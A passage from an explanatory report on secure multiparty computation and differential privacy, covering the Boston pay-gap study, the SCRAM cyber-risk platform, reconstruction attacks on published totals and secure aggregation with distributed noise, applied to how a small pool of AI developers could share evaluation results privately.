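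The payrolls stay private only if the university and the council don't collude. If the university gave the council the individual masked figures, the council could subtract each mask and read every employer's payroll, and the employers would probably never find out. Two institutions could therefore expose everyone in Boston, whereas in the six-developer scheme it took five colluders to expose the sixth developer.

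Lapets and colleagues argue that neither institution has a reason to collude, since both benefit from completing the study and obtaining an employer's private data would expose them to legal liability. Some employers still made both institutions sign non-disclosure agreements covering the data, even though the masked data contained no meaningful information. The researchers thought a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties would be more useful, and it would fit the actual risk better. The council's role could also be split among several organisations, and employers would then need only one of them to be honest. AI developers could copy the two-institution arrangement if they could agree on two organisations that they all trusted not to collude.

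### Who took part, and why

About 40 employers contributed payroll data in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. The first published report covered 69 companies with 112,600 employees and almost $11 billion in annual pay, and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. That figure compares the average pay of all women with that of all men, so it reflects who holds the better-paid jobs as well as any pay difference within a job.

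The table adds later rounds from four sources: Lapets, Jansen and colleagues' *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*; the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *BWWC 2021 Annual Report Data* (2021) and *2023 Annual Report* (2023); and Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). The 2019 and 2021 rounds found the same gap.

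| Round | Workers covered | Share of area workforce | Women's pay per dollar of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 112,600 | 11% | 77 cents |
| 2017 | 166,705 | 16% | 76 cents |
| 2021 | about 156,000 | 14% | 70 cents |
| 2023 | 165,475 | 17% | 79 cents |
| 2025 | 125,000 | 11% | 88 cents |

The improvement since 2021 is hard to interpret. Between 2023 and 2025, the gap shrank from 21 cents to 12, but the number of workers covered also fell by a quarter. If the employers that dropped out had unusually large gaps, the average would have improved even if no employer changed what it paid. Comparing only the employers that took part in both rounds would test this, but the published totals don't allow it, and as Himmelsbach and colleagues explain, the council has to settle its questions before each session starts. Dropouts would be a bigger problem in a pool of six developers, where one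 departure would remove a sixth of the data.

The cryptography helped to recruit employers, but only after a lot of persuasion. The university tested the system with five of the council's lead sponsors, including State Street and MassMutual, and the results persuaded dozens of others to join. The researchers credit the protocol's simplicity, which let executives understand what they were agreeing to. In return, each employer learns privately how its pay gaps rank against those of the other participants. A rank among a hundred employers reveals little about any one of them, but if six AI developers received ranks, the one ranked first would learn that all five rivals had scored lower.

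Most of these explanations come from people who built or ran the system. Many employers that signed the compact have not contributed data. At the time of the first report, 181 had signed and 69 had contributed. Wojtanik's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* reported over 250 signers in 2023. Only 101 organisations contributed in 2025. Removing the lawyers' main objection was apparently necessary, but it wasn't enough to get every employer that had promised to take part to do so.

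### Catching mistakes without seeing the data

One employer that enters its payroll in the wrong units can ruin the total, and nobody can look through the submissions to find the mistake. The web page therefore checks the figures before the browser masks them and highlights entries that look wrong. Employers can also resubmit during the session, which usually lasts two weeks. The server stores a scrambled version of each employer's email address and uses it to replace that employer's old masked figures with the new ones.

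It was hard to find out whether people could use the page, because ordinary web-tracking tools could have weakened the privacy guarantees. Qin, Lapets and colleagues therefore collected the usage statistics through multiparty computation too, as they describe in *From Usability to Secure Computing and Back Again*.

Mistakes are often impossible to undo once a session has ended. The university team nearly had this problem in March 2018, when nine companies used a modified version of the system to total their spending with minority-owned businesses. One company's figure was above the system's limit of 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion. During the session, the team rebuilt everyone's shares with a higher limit, without decrypting any of them. The repair revealed that the company's figure was above the old limit, but anyone could already have inferred that from its public earnings reports.

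These checks can only catch figures that look wrong. The council's 2023 report gives a gap of 70 cents for "operatives", a category of manual workers, meaning women earned 30 cents for every dollar men earned. The next largest gap in base pay was 32 cents, for sales workers. Women's share of operative jobs had also risen by nine percentage points in two years. A large employer with many low-paid women may have joined, or someone may have mistyped a number, but the council can't open the submissions to find out.

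Such checks would help even less if AI developers were reporting whether a model had crossed a threshold, because a wrong answer of 0 or 1 always looks plausible, unlike a payroll that is a thousand times too large.

### Exact totals in a large pool

The 2016 technical report doesn't describe adding noise to the results. The council computes the exact total, and the researchers left differential privacy for future work. The main safeguard on the output is that the server won't release a result until at least five employers have submitted data. Six AI developers would meet that minimum, but an exact count of 6 would reveal every developer's answer.

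The employers' main protection is the size of the pool. In the first report, the average employer supplied about 1.4% of the data, compared with 17% for each of six developers. To find one company's payroll by subtraction, an outsider would need the other 68 payrolls, which companies guard closely. A participating company would still need 67, since it knows only its own. In the salary model of Baccarini and colleagues, 24 unknown inputs were enough to keep the loss of uncertainty to 1%. Individual workers have further protection because their employer combines their pay with that of their colleagues before submitting anything. A payroll total also has no maximum, so it can't reveal every input the way a count of yes-or-no answers does when everyone answers yes.

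But employers differ greatly in size, which these comparisons ignore. Webb, Protivash and colleagues point out in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) that business data are highly skewed and that extreme outliers often contribute much of a total. If one hospital group paid nine-tenths of the wages in a cell of the table, the published total would be only 11% higher than the group's payroll there, so the other employers' wages would do little to hide it.

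The riskiest cells are therefore those where few employers have any workers, or where one employer dominates. In the 2023 report, only 0.1% of the white women covered, fewer than 250 people, worked in craft jobs, and one or two employers might account for most of them. The council combined some small racial groups into "other", which helps protect individual workers but not necessarily employers, since the combined group could still come mostly from one company.

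The protocol can keep the council from noticing this problem. The five-employer minimum applies to the session as a whole, and a masked zero looks like any other masked number. So if 68 employers entered zero in a cell and one entered $3 million, the council would see a total of $3 million and couldn't tell it was one company's payroll. Employers could fix this by also submitting a 1 for each cell in which they have workers. The council would then know how many employers contributed to each total and could withhold totals that came from too few. Breaking the results down by industry, which the council was considering at the time of the first report, would create many more cells with few employers.

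Even with 69 employers, adding enough noise to hide any one employer's entire contribution would have made the results much less accurate. Suppose the largest payroll in the first report was $1 billion. At ε = 1, Laplace noise on the overall total would have had an average error of $1 billion, or about 9% of the employers' combined payroll. The pay gap depends on separate totals for men and women, so errors of that size could easily have hidden a difference of 23 cents.

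### The statewide version

Massachusetts has since adopted the technology and added noise. A 2024 state law requires employers with more than 100 workers to file workforce data. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close* describes a system in which companies mask their pay totals, the university receives the masked totals, and an independent third party receives the masks.

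The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2025), however, describes a process in which researchers saw the data. Private and non-profit employers filed 3,014 forms covering more than 816,000 workers. Researchers extracted the data on computers that were never connected to the internet and corrected large errors by hand. They used multiparty computation only for the analysis that followed. Employers therefore had to trust the people handling their forms, but those people could fix mistakes that nobody in the Boston study could have seen. The forms contained no pay data for private employers, because the federal form they are based on no longer includes it. The state has therefore pooled figures on who holds which jobs, but not yet on the private-sector pay gap.

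The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) gives the privacy settings for data on 760,000 workers at private and non-profit employers. The researchers used ε = 1.1875, close to the value in the six-developer example, and each published count has a 95% chance of being within 45 people of the figure in their data. The study combined multiparty computation and differential privacy on data from more than a thousand organisations.

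According to the report, the noise prevents re-identification of any person or organisation, but it is too small to give a whole employer that protection. Suppose an employer with 500 female workers is removed from the data. The published number of women is within 45 of the true figure 95% of the time, with or without that employer, and the two ranges don't overlap. A result in the range for the full data therefore has a probability of at least 95% if the employer is included and at most 5% if it isn't, a ratio of at least 19. An ε of 1.1875 allows a ratio of only 3.3. The guarantee can hold for one worker, but a sizeable employer has to rely on the other employers' data to hide its own.

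Organisations with at least 2,500 workers accounted for 46% of the workers in the 2026 data. To hide an organisation with exactly 2,500 workers at the same ε, the researchers would have to add Laplace noise with a 95% range of about ±6,300 people, even if they published only a single count. AI developers would need this stronger kind of guarantee, which hides a whole organisation.

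## The SCRAM cyber-risk study: six firms and what their totals revealed

The Boston employers' best protection was that there were so many of them. AI developers would be more like six large companies that pooled records of their own security failures in 2020. That group was as small as a pool of AI developers would be, and its data were just as sensitive, because a list of the defences a company lacks would help an attacker and a list of its losses would help a plaintiff.

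*SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes the platform that MIT researchers built and the companies used. The name stands for Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment* (Hogan, Luther and colleagues) explains why companies would want such a platform. No company can afford to fix every weakness, and each sees only the attacks on itself, so pooled data would help it judge which weaknesses attackers are likely to exploit.

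### A total that every firm must help unlock

SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Each firm fills in a spreadsheet and encrypts every cell. The platform adds up the matching cells from all the firms to produce an encrypted spreadsheet of totals. The firms then decrypt the totals together, each using its own secret key.

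In a simplified version of the joint unlocking, each firm i holds a secret key sᵢ, and the data are encrypted under the sum of the keys, s = s₁ + … + s₆, which nobody knows. The encrypted total is a pair (u, v), where v = u·s + total. Each firm sends in u·sᵢ, and subtracting all six pieces from v leaves the total. In a real scheme, u and the keys are long lists of numbers, and small random errors prevent anyone from recovering a key from a piece. Rounding at the end removes the errors.

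If one firm refuses to send its piece, nobody learns the total. Nor can the other five firms and the server decrypt a firm's submission without that firm's help. This is stronger protection than in the Boston arrangement, where two institutions together could have read every payroll. A dishonest server could still try to trick the firms into decrypting one firm's submission by presenting it as the total, so each firm needs a way to check what it is decrypting, such as repeating the addition on the encrypted submissions.

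AI developers' lawyers would probably like this veto, but each firm has to use it before seeing the total. If the count is unanimous, a firm that would object to releasing it finds out only after helping to release it.

*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) calls SCRAM a relatively simple prototype. Participants had to enter their data by hand on computers with no network connection, and the platform could only count and add.

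### What the firms learned

The six firms ran two computations. One counted how many firms had adopted each of 171 security measures. The other added up the losses from 49 incidents according to which measures had failed. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* instead reports seven firms, 50 incidents and "nearly 200" measures. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* says one firm had formatted its data wrongly, which might explain the missing firm and incident.

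Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failures to prevent malware, communication over unauthorised ports (network entry points that should be closed), and poor management of system activity logs. The ports result surprised the researchers because every firm had said that it blocked unauthorised ports. This finding is valuable to a security chief because it suggests that a defence everyone reports having often fails in practice, which no firm could have learned from its own records.

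The count was also unanimous, so it revealed every firm's answer, and the firms' only protection was that MIT News didn't name them. AI developers couldn't rely on anonymity because there are so few of them.

With 171 measures, unanimous counts are hard to avoid. If each firm independently had an 80% chance of adopting each measure, about 45 of the 171 counts would be 6 out of 6. About 67 more would be 5 out of 6, which is nearly as revealing.

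### Recovering six answers from three totals

Totals that look harmless can reveal individual answers when someone combines them. *Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024), an MIT thesis whose advisers included two of the platform's creators, found that SCRAM protects the computation but guarantees nothing about what the results reveal. Magrefty demonstrated this with a linear program that extracts sensitive information about individual parties from the totals.

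A linear program finds the largest or smallest value that a quantity can take, given a set of linear equations and limits. An attacker treats each firm's answer as an unknown and each published total as an equation, then uses the program to find the smallest and largest answer that each firm could have given. The attacker learns a firm's answer exactly if the two values are equal, and approximately if they are close.

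In this invented example, six firms, A to F, each answer 1 if they have a particular security measure and 0 if not. They publish the total for all six, for the four American firms, and for the three banks.

| Published total | Result | Sets of answers still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 64 |
| All six firms | 4 of 6 | 15 |
| American firms (A, B, C and D) | 2 of 4 | 6 |
| Banks (A, B and E) | 1 of 3 | 1 |

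The American firms gave two of the four yeses, so E and F gave the other two. Since E is a bank and only one bank has the measure, A and B don't have it, and the two American yeses came from C and D. An outsider who knows which firms belong to which group can therefore work out all six answers, even though none of the three counts was unanimous.

Three equations with six unknowns normally have infinitely many solutions. The attack works because every answer is between 0 and 1, so E and F can add up to 2 only if both are 1. AI developers could expose their individual answers in the same way by breaking down a threshold count by country and by whether the developer releases its model weights.

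Differential privacy would stop this attack, but the counts would be of little use. Firms A and B appear in all three counts, so a total ε of 1 for each firm leaves an ε of 1/3 for each count. Each count would then be exact 17% of the time, and all three would be exact about one time in 220.

### Four incidents among 25 firms

Reynolds and colleagues later used SCRAM with 25 firms from one industry. Their combined annual revenue was $23 billion, slightly less than that of the average firm in the 2020 study. Between January 2021 and June 2023, three of the firms reported four incidents with losses above $5,000, for a total of $580,000. SCRAM also counted losses by size, which showed two firms in the band from $50,000 to $500,000 and one in the band from $5,000 to $50,000.

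The researchers then estimated the largest firm's loss by subtraction, much as an attacker would have. They reduced the total by $50,000 for the firm in the lower band and by another $50,000 for the second firm in the upper band, which left $480,000. They rounded this down to $450,000 to allow for uncertainty. They did this to draw a curve showing how a firm's likely loss depends on its security, not to expose anyone. The curve required separate losses as well as an average.

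The estimate depends on guesses about where each loss falls within its band. Even without those guesses, the largest loss must have been between $265,000 and $500,000 if the bands describe each firm's combined losses. The second firm in the upper band could work out the largest loss to within $45,000, because it knows its own loss and that the smallest was between $5,000 and $50,000.

The published losses for each failed measure reveal more. Firms could attribute an incident to up to five failed measures, and SCRAM divided the loss equally among them.

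| Failed measure | Losses |
|---|---|
| Evaluating employees' security skills | $325,000 |
| Regular training | $90,000 |
| Testing backups | $75,000 |
| Storing backups offline | $75,000 |
| Multi-factor authentication | $15,000 |

The firms attributed $325,000 in losses to employee skills and $255,000 to the other four measures combined. At least one firm must have blamed an incident on employee skills alone, because if the firms had always blamed another measure too, the losses for employee skills couldn't have exceeded the combined losses for the other four.

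Because there were only four incidents, it is also possible to calculate a minimum cost for those blamed on employee skills alone. If there was just one, the other three added limited amounts to the employee-skills figure: at most $15,000 for the one that involved multi-factor authentication, and at most $90,000 and $75,000 for the remaining two. That leaves at least $145,000 for the incident blamed on employee skills alone. If there were two such incidents, their combined cost must have been higher.

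The paper doesn't identify the firms or even the industry, so these figures alone don't link a loss to a named firm. But if one of the firms had publicly disclosed a breach, readers who knew that it had taken part could use the figures to estimate the breach's cost and perhaps infer its cause.

The pool of 25 also gave the three firms less protection than its size suggests. The other 22 reported no losses, so they helped hide which firms had suffered incidents but not how large the losses were. A pool of AI incident reports could easily have the same problem, with most developers reporting zero in any given quarter.

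### How few statistics an attacker needs

Researchers have known for two decades that exact totals can leak information about the data behind them. *Research highlights*, a survey by the privacy consultant Ted of attacks that exploit such leaks, starts from a theorem by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, which shows that an attacker can reconstruct part of a data set from enough reasonably accurate statistics about it. The US Census Bureau later attacked its own 2010 tables and found it could reconstruct more than 97 million records with certainty.

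A release can reveal facts about individual records even if it has far fewer tables than the Census Bureau publishes. Ted describes an attack called "generate-then-verify" that works on smaller releases. The attacker lists possible claims about individual records, then uses a program to check which ones hold in every data set that fits the published statistics. The conclusion that at least one incident was blamed on employee skills alone is one such claim, and it holds even though the totals don't determine all four incidents.

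*DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) tested releases with fewer statistics than people. The attacker knows some facts about a target, such as age and location, and wants to infer a sensitive one. The attack first looks for a value of the sensitive attribute that fits all the published counts, then excludes that value and searches again. If nothing else fits, the value is certain. Otherwise, a machine-learning model trained on similar data picks the most likely value.

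On US census data, the attack correctly flagged 14% of the people it was looking for while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. Most people were not exposed at this level of confidence, but a minority were very exposed, and an average measure of risk would miss them. To make sure that the attack relied on the published counts, the researchers had replaced everyone's sensitive attribute with a random value that couldn't be guessed from their other characteristics. In real data those characteristics would help the attacker, so the test is conservative. The published version, *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics* (2026), also reports that the attack works well when the attacker has only synthetic data to train on.

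By this standard, the SCRAM studies published a lot. The 2020 adoption study produced 171 counts from six firms, or more than 28 per firm. The later study computed 161 totals from 25 firms, or about six per firm. These ratios somewhat overstate the danger because many of the totals concern separate questions. For example, a count of firms that test their backups doesn't directly reveal which firms patch their software. The totals for losses are riskier because they all describe the same few incidents. A single threshold count from six AI developers would be one-sixth of a statistic per developer, but if all six gave the same answer, the count would still reveal each developer's answer.

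### Why standard noise was not enough

Magrefty concluded that existing privacy methods are inadequate for data sets this small. For example, changing one firm's data could change all 171 adoption counts, so protecting the whole firm at ε = 1 leaves an ε of 1/171 for each count. The average error would then be about 171, though no count can be higher than 6. Looser versions of differential privacy, which allow a small chance that the guarantee fails, would still leave errors of a few dozen.

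The firms could publish far fewer counts or accept a weaker guarantee. Magrefty based his guarantees for SCRAM partly on differential privacy and partly on preventing "predicate singling out", in which an attacker finds a description that fits exactly one record in the data. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim introduced this concept in 2020 to define mathematically the idea of singling someone out in European data protection law.

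Sometimes this happens by luck. If a description fits a random record with probability w, it fits exactly one of n records with probability

n · w · (1 − w)^(n−1).

If each of six firms has a one-in-six chance of fitting a description, exactly one firm will fit it 40% of the time, even if the attacker has seen no statistics. Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so specific that they are unlikely to match exactly one firm by luck. A method is secure if its output gives an attacker almost no chance of finding such a description that does match exactly one firm.

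This standard suits a large database of people better than a small pool of developers. A count of 6 out of 6 reveals every developer's answer but doesn't single anyone out, because "crossed the threshold" fits all six. The definition also describes what happens as a data set grows, and it sets no limit on the risk when n is 6. Developers worried about rivals learning their results would still need differential privacy or something like it.

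### Two remedies for small pools

Magrefty proposed two methods for small data sets. One, "integer-binary randomized response", converts a whole number into yes-or-no answers and randomises them. For example, Reynolds and colleagues used a four-level scale on which a firm has implemented a measure not at all, partially, largely or fully. One way to convert a rating is to ask three questions: Is the measure at least partially implemented? Is it at least largely implemented? Is it fully implemented? The number of yeses gives the level from 0 to 3. Each firm then flips some of its answers at random, as the six developers could have done with theirs.

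Flipping an answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) makes it ε-differentially private, and a firm's total ε is the sum of the ε values for all the questions it answers. To protect a whole rating at ε = 1, the firm gives each of the three answers an ε of one-third, which means flipping each with probability 42%.

Flipping ratings at random makes the estimates less accurate. With six firms, the estimated average rating would have a standard deviation of 2.1 levels, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 3. With 84 contributors, it would fall to about 0.6. These figures are for a single measure, and protecting a firm's ratings on all 22 measures in the later study would require much more flipping. In a small pool, the estimates are usable only if the firms ask very few questions or accept a large ε.

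Randomised answers fit well with SCRAM, because the platform only has to add them. Firms can encrypt their randomised answers so that nobody sees more than the noisy total. Suppose the six developers did this at ε = 1. A rival who knew the other five true answers, but not which developers had flipped theirs, would guess developer A's true answer correctly 59% of the time, compared with 73% if A had published its randomised answer. If the other five colluded, they could subtract their own randomised answers from the total, which would bring their success rate back to 73%.

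The other method groups similar values into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each cluster. Magrefty's aim was to hide individual values while preserving the overall distribution and the relative sizes of the numbers. If six firms lost $0.1 million, $0.2 million, $0.3 million, $4 million, $5 million and $30 million, they could report three firms averaging $0.2 million, two averaging $4.5 million and one at $30 million. These figures are much more informative than a single average of $6.6 million.

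But it exposes the largest loss exactly. The firm that lost $4 million can also double the middle average and subtract its own loss to find that the other firm in its cluster lost $5 million. Requiring at least three firms in each cluster would help. The top cluster would then average $13 million, and the firm that lost $4 million would learn only that the other two lost $35 million in total.

Clustering alone can't satisfy differential privacy for any ε, whatever the minimum cluster size. If the $5 million loss had been $8 million, the top average would have been $14 million instead of $13 million. A published average of $13 million is therefore certain with the original loss and impossible with the changed one, and no finite e^ε can bound the ratio of those probabilities. The firms would have to add random noise to both the averages and the choice of clusters, since both depend on the data.

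Clustering may still be reasonable for companies that only want to keep their exact figures from their peers. But it is useful because it preserves how the values are distributed, and in a pool of six, that distribution can itself be sensitive. For example, it could reveal that one developer's model is far more dangerous than all the others.

### Eighty-three municipalities

Baral, Reynolds and colleagues (2024), in *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*, used secure computation to collect data from 83 municipalities. They produced benchmarks of security, incident rates and expected losses, and identified security education and incident response as early priorities for governments. Weitzner (2024), in *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, gives some of the figures, for 84 municipalities. On a scale from 0 to 100, the municipalities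 rated the maturity of their backups at 84 on average and their incident response at 21.

In a pool of this size, one municipality can move such an average by at most 1.2 points, compared with 16.7 points for one of six firms. At ε = 1, a single published average would be within 3.6 points of the true figure 95% of the time. The group could therefore publish its weak score for incident response with formal protection for each municipality. Publishing averages for all ten defences that Weitzner rates for maturity would increase the margin on each to 36 points. The gap between backups and incident response would probably still show, but most smaller differences would disappear.

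The loss figures benefit much less from the larger pool. Weitzner puts the yearly chance of an incident at 1.6% per municipality, or about 1.3 incidents a year across all 84. Unless the survey covered many years, the average loss of $157,688 must come from a few incidents, and one expensive attack could have changed it so much that noise large enough to hide the attack would also hide the average.

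## Secure aggregation on phones: who adds the noise

Formal protection reduced accuracy much less when the pool grew from six firms to 84 municipalities, and a pool of phones can include thousands or millions of devices. Phone makers want totals that show how often an app crashes or which words people type. Researchers at Google and Apple did much of the work on combining secure aggregation with differential privacy for such systems. Their tools therefore suit large numbers of devices that often lose their connection, and some work much less well for six companies.

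Collecting usage statistics from devices is called telemetry. A related use is federated learning, which trains a model without collecting the training data. Each phone improves a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes, as a long list of numbers. Even this list is sensitive. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a typical keyboard model, where some of the numbers change only if the user has typed a particular word, so the list reveals which words the user typed recently. But the server needs only the sum of the phones' lists to improve the shared model.

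### Masks that cancel

Suppose phones 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 4, 7 and 2, and a server should learn only that they add up to 13. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask. The lower-numbered phone adds the mask to its value, and the other phone subtracts it. The arithmetic is again modulo 101.

| | Phone 1 | Phone 2 | Phone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private number | 4 | 7 | 2 |
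| Mask for phones 1 and 2 | +30 | −30 | |
| Mask for phones 1 and 3 | +58 | | −58 |
| Mask for phones 2 and 3 | | +77 | −77 |
| Sent to the server | 92 | 54 | 69 |

Each of the three numbers sent to the server looks random by itself, but they add up to 215, which is 13 modulo 101. The masks cancel because each one is added once and subtracted once.

Any two phones can generate the same masks without sending them to each other. Each phone has a secret key and a matching public key. Both phones compute the same random seed by each combining its own secret key with the other's public key. They then expand the seed into as many masks as they need, which could be millions for a large model.

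### When a phone drops out

If phone 3 loses its connection before sending its 69, the server can add only 92 and 54, which gives 45 modulo 101. The correct total for the two remaining phones is 11. The extra 34 is the sum, modulo 101, of 58 and 77, the masks those phones shared with phone 3. Phone 3's message would have cancelled them.

Phones 1 and 2 could tell the server those two masks, but another phone might drop out while they were doing so. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which each phone, before sending any data, splits its secret key into shares and distributes them to the other phones. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. For t = 2, one can picture the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share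 as another point on the line. Two points determine the line, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. Phones 1 and 2 send the server their shares of phone 3's key, and the server rebuilds the key, recalculates the two masks and removes them.

This creates a new danger if phone 3 was only slow. Its 69 might arrive just after the server has worked out phone 3's masks. The server could then calculate phone 3's private number as 69 + 58 + 77, which is 2 modulo 101.

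To prevent this, each phone also adds a second mask that only it knows, and distributes shares of that mask as well as of its key. If phone 3's second mask is 41, it sends 9 instead of 69. For each phone, the others reveal their shares of its key if it dropped out, or of its second mask if it didn't, but never both. If the 9 arrives late, removing the pairwise masks gives 43, and the second mask still hides the 2.

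A dishonest server could try to get both kinds of share by telling some phones that phone 3 had dropped out and others that it hadn't. To prevent this, the phones sign the list of survivors the server shows them, and reveal no shares until they see t signatures on the same list. Two contradictory lists would need 2t signatures. Honest phones sign only one list, but c colluding phones could sign both, so with n phones the server can collect at most n + c signatures. The protocol is therefore safe if 2t > n + c. Since t phones have to stay until the end, up to n − t can drop out. With 1,000 phones, 100 of them colluding, t can be as low as 551, so up to 449 phones can drop out.

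Dropouts also add a lot of computing for the server, which has to recalculate the masks each missing phone shared with every remaining phone. In a simulation with 1,000 phones, each sending 100,000 numbers, the server took 5 seconds when every phone finished and almost 7 minutes when 30% dropped out.

### Noise added by each contributor alone

The protocol so far produces an exact total. Chen, Cormode and colleagues (2023) point out in *Federated Experiment Design under Distributed Differential Privacy* that secure aggregation by itself doesn't provide differential privacy, so someone has to add noise.

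In central differential privacy, a trusted party sees all the data and adds one random draw to the total. In local differential privacy, each contributor randomises its own data before anyone else sees them, so it doesn't have to trust anyone. Randomized response is a local method.

In the six-developer example, the error of randomized response was √(n/2) times that of geometric noise added to the total. To derive that ratio, suppose each contributor flips its answer with probability q = 1/(1 + e^ε). If it reports y, which is 0 or 1, then (y − q)/(1 − 2q) is correct on average as an estimate of its true answer. The variance of y is q(1 − q) whether the true answer is yes or no, so the variance of the estimate is

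q(1 − q)/(1 − 2q)² = e^ε/(e^ε − 1)².

Adding up n independent estimates gives n times this variance. With central privacy, one draw from the geometric mechanism has the variance

2α/(1 − α)² = 2e^ε/(e^ε − 1)², where α = e^−ε.

Local noise therefore has n/2 times the variance of one central draw, whatever ε is. Its standard error is √(n/2) times as large, or about 700 times for a million phones and 1.7 times for six developers.

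With a million phones and ε = 1, local noise gives an error of about 960, or 0.1% of the phones. That is small enough to measure how many people use a popular feature, but too large to count the phones affected by a crash if there are only 500 of them. If the noise were drawn once, centrally, the error would be about 1.4.

### A share of the noise from every phone

Phone makers want the accuracy of central noise without asking users to trust the server. Distributed differential privacy achieves this by having each phone add a small part of the noise. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, describe a complete system in which each phone:

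1. Shrinks its list of changes if the list exceeds an agreed size, so that no phone can affect the total too much.
2. Rescales the numbers and rounds them randomly to whole numbers, because the masks work only on whole numbers. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise, which is right on average.
3. Adds a whole number of random noise to each entry. The probability of noise x is proportional to e^(−x²/(2σ²)), a whole-number version of the bell curve known as the discrete Gaussian.
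4. Masks the result and sends it.

The masks cancel in the total but the noise remains, so the server gets only a noisy sum. If each of n phones adds noise with variance σ², the total noise has variance nσ². The sum of several discrete Gaussians isn't exactly a discrete Gaussian, but Kairouz and colleagues prove that the difference is usually negligible.

If 10,000 phones each hold a yes or no and add noise with σ = 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 100, or 1% of the number of phones. The total has an ε of about 0.1 under the looser version of differential privacy that such systems use, with an allowed failure probability of one in a million. The same formula gives an ε of about 5.8 for one phone's noisy answer, because most of a phone's privacy comes from the noise that the other phones add. Each phone therefore has very little protection if the masks fail.

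Training a model is harder to protect than publishing a single count, because the server publishes many sums and each uses up some of the privacy allowance. Kairouz and colleagues tested their system by training a model to predict the next word in public Stack Overflow posts. They used 1,000 simulated phones in each round, which they describe as similar to real deployments. Two of their noise settings gave ε values of about 10 and 234, and a third, meant to preserve accuracy, used much less noise than either. So even with 1,000 phones per round, a useful model may come with a very weak formal guarantee. Even six developers can get stronger protection than this if they publish only a single count.

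### Choosing contributors secretly

The values of 10 and 234 also rely on each round using a secret random sample of the phones. An attacker who doesn't know whether a phone took part learns less about it. Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, estimate that for typical systems, secret sampling can reduce ε from about 100 to about 1. If each contributor takes part with probability γ, then ε falls to

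ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)).

Six developers would gain nothing from this. If each took part with probability one-half and they doubled the resulting count, sampling would reduce an ε of 1 to 0.62. But if the true count were 4, the doubled count would have a standard deviation of 3.4, because chance would decide how many of the four yeses were included and doubling the count would also double the noise. The developers could reach the same ε by including everyone and adding more geometric noise, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Sampling would also require them to hide who took part, which is difficult when everyone knows the members.

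Gaussian noise is a poor choice for six developers too. A count with ε = 1 and a one-in-a-million failure probability would need Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5.4 by Kairouz and colleagues' formula, compared with 1.36 for geometric noise.

Developers can instead split geometric noise into independent shares. Each of n developers draws two numbers from a negative binomial distribution with parameters 1/n and α, and adds the difference to its answer. The sum of the n differences has exactly the geometric mechanism's distribution.

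### Colluders can subtract their own noise

Each contributor knows the noise it added and can subtract it from the published total. Heikkilä (2024), in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, concludes that the noise from the other contributors has to be sufficient by itself. If up to c contributors might collude, the remaining n − c must supply all the noise that the guarantee requires. Call the variance of that noise V. Each contributor then adds a share with variance V/(n − c), and the total noise has variance

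n · V/(n − c).

Protecting 1,000 phones against 100 colluders therefore multiplies the variance by 1.11. Protecting each of six developers against the other five multiplies it by 6, because each has to add enough noise to protect itself alone. Randomized response, in which each developer randomly flips its own answers, protects against the same five colluders but multiplies the variance by only 3, so it is more accurate than noise shares in this case.

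Privacy would be weaker if the developers made no allowance for collusion. If five developers subtracted their answers and their noise from a count at ε = 1, they would be left with the sixth developer's answer plus its own small share of the noise, which is zero 86% of the time. The (1 + p)/2 relationship from the six-developer example implies that the colluders would guess the sixth answer correctly 93% of the time, compared with 73% if they couldn't subtract any noise.

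A developer acting alone gains much less. If it somehow knew the other four answers, it could subtract its own noise and guess the remaining answer correctly 76% of the time. The noise also protects developers against outsiders who collect threshold results from published safety reports, because those reports would not reveal it. Several developers would have to share their noise deliberately to do serious damage. A contract could forbid that, and each developer's software could delete its noise as soon as it sent its answer.

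The scheme also relies on every developer adding its noise. A developer that skipped this step would weaken the others' protection in the same way as a colluder, and the masks would hide the omission. Generating the noise from one shared secret would not solve the problem. Kairouz and colleagues point out that any contributor could then recreate all of the noise and subtract it from the total.

### Noise that nobody knows

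The best noise for a small pool is one draw that nobody knows. The developers can generate it inside the secure computation:

1. Each developer picks a secret random number between 0 and 2⁴⁰ − 1 and splits it into shares.
2. The developers add up the shares they hold, modulo 2⁴⁰. They now hold shares of a combined number that is equally likely to be any value, as long as at least one of them picked its number randomly and kept it secret.
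3. Still working with shares, they compare the combined number with a list of cut-offs. At ε = 1, one range covering 46% of the possible values gives noise of 0, two ranges covering 17% each give +1 and −1, and so on.
4. They add the shares of the noise to the shares of their answers and reveal only the result.

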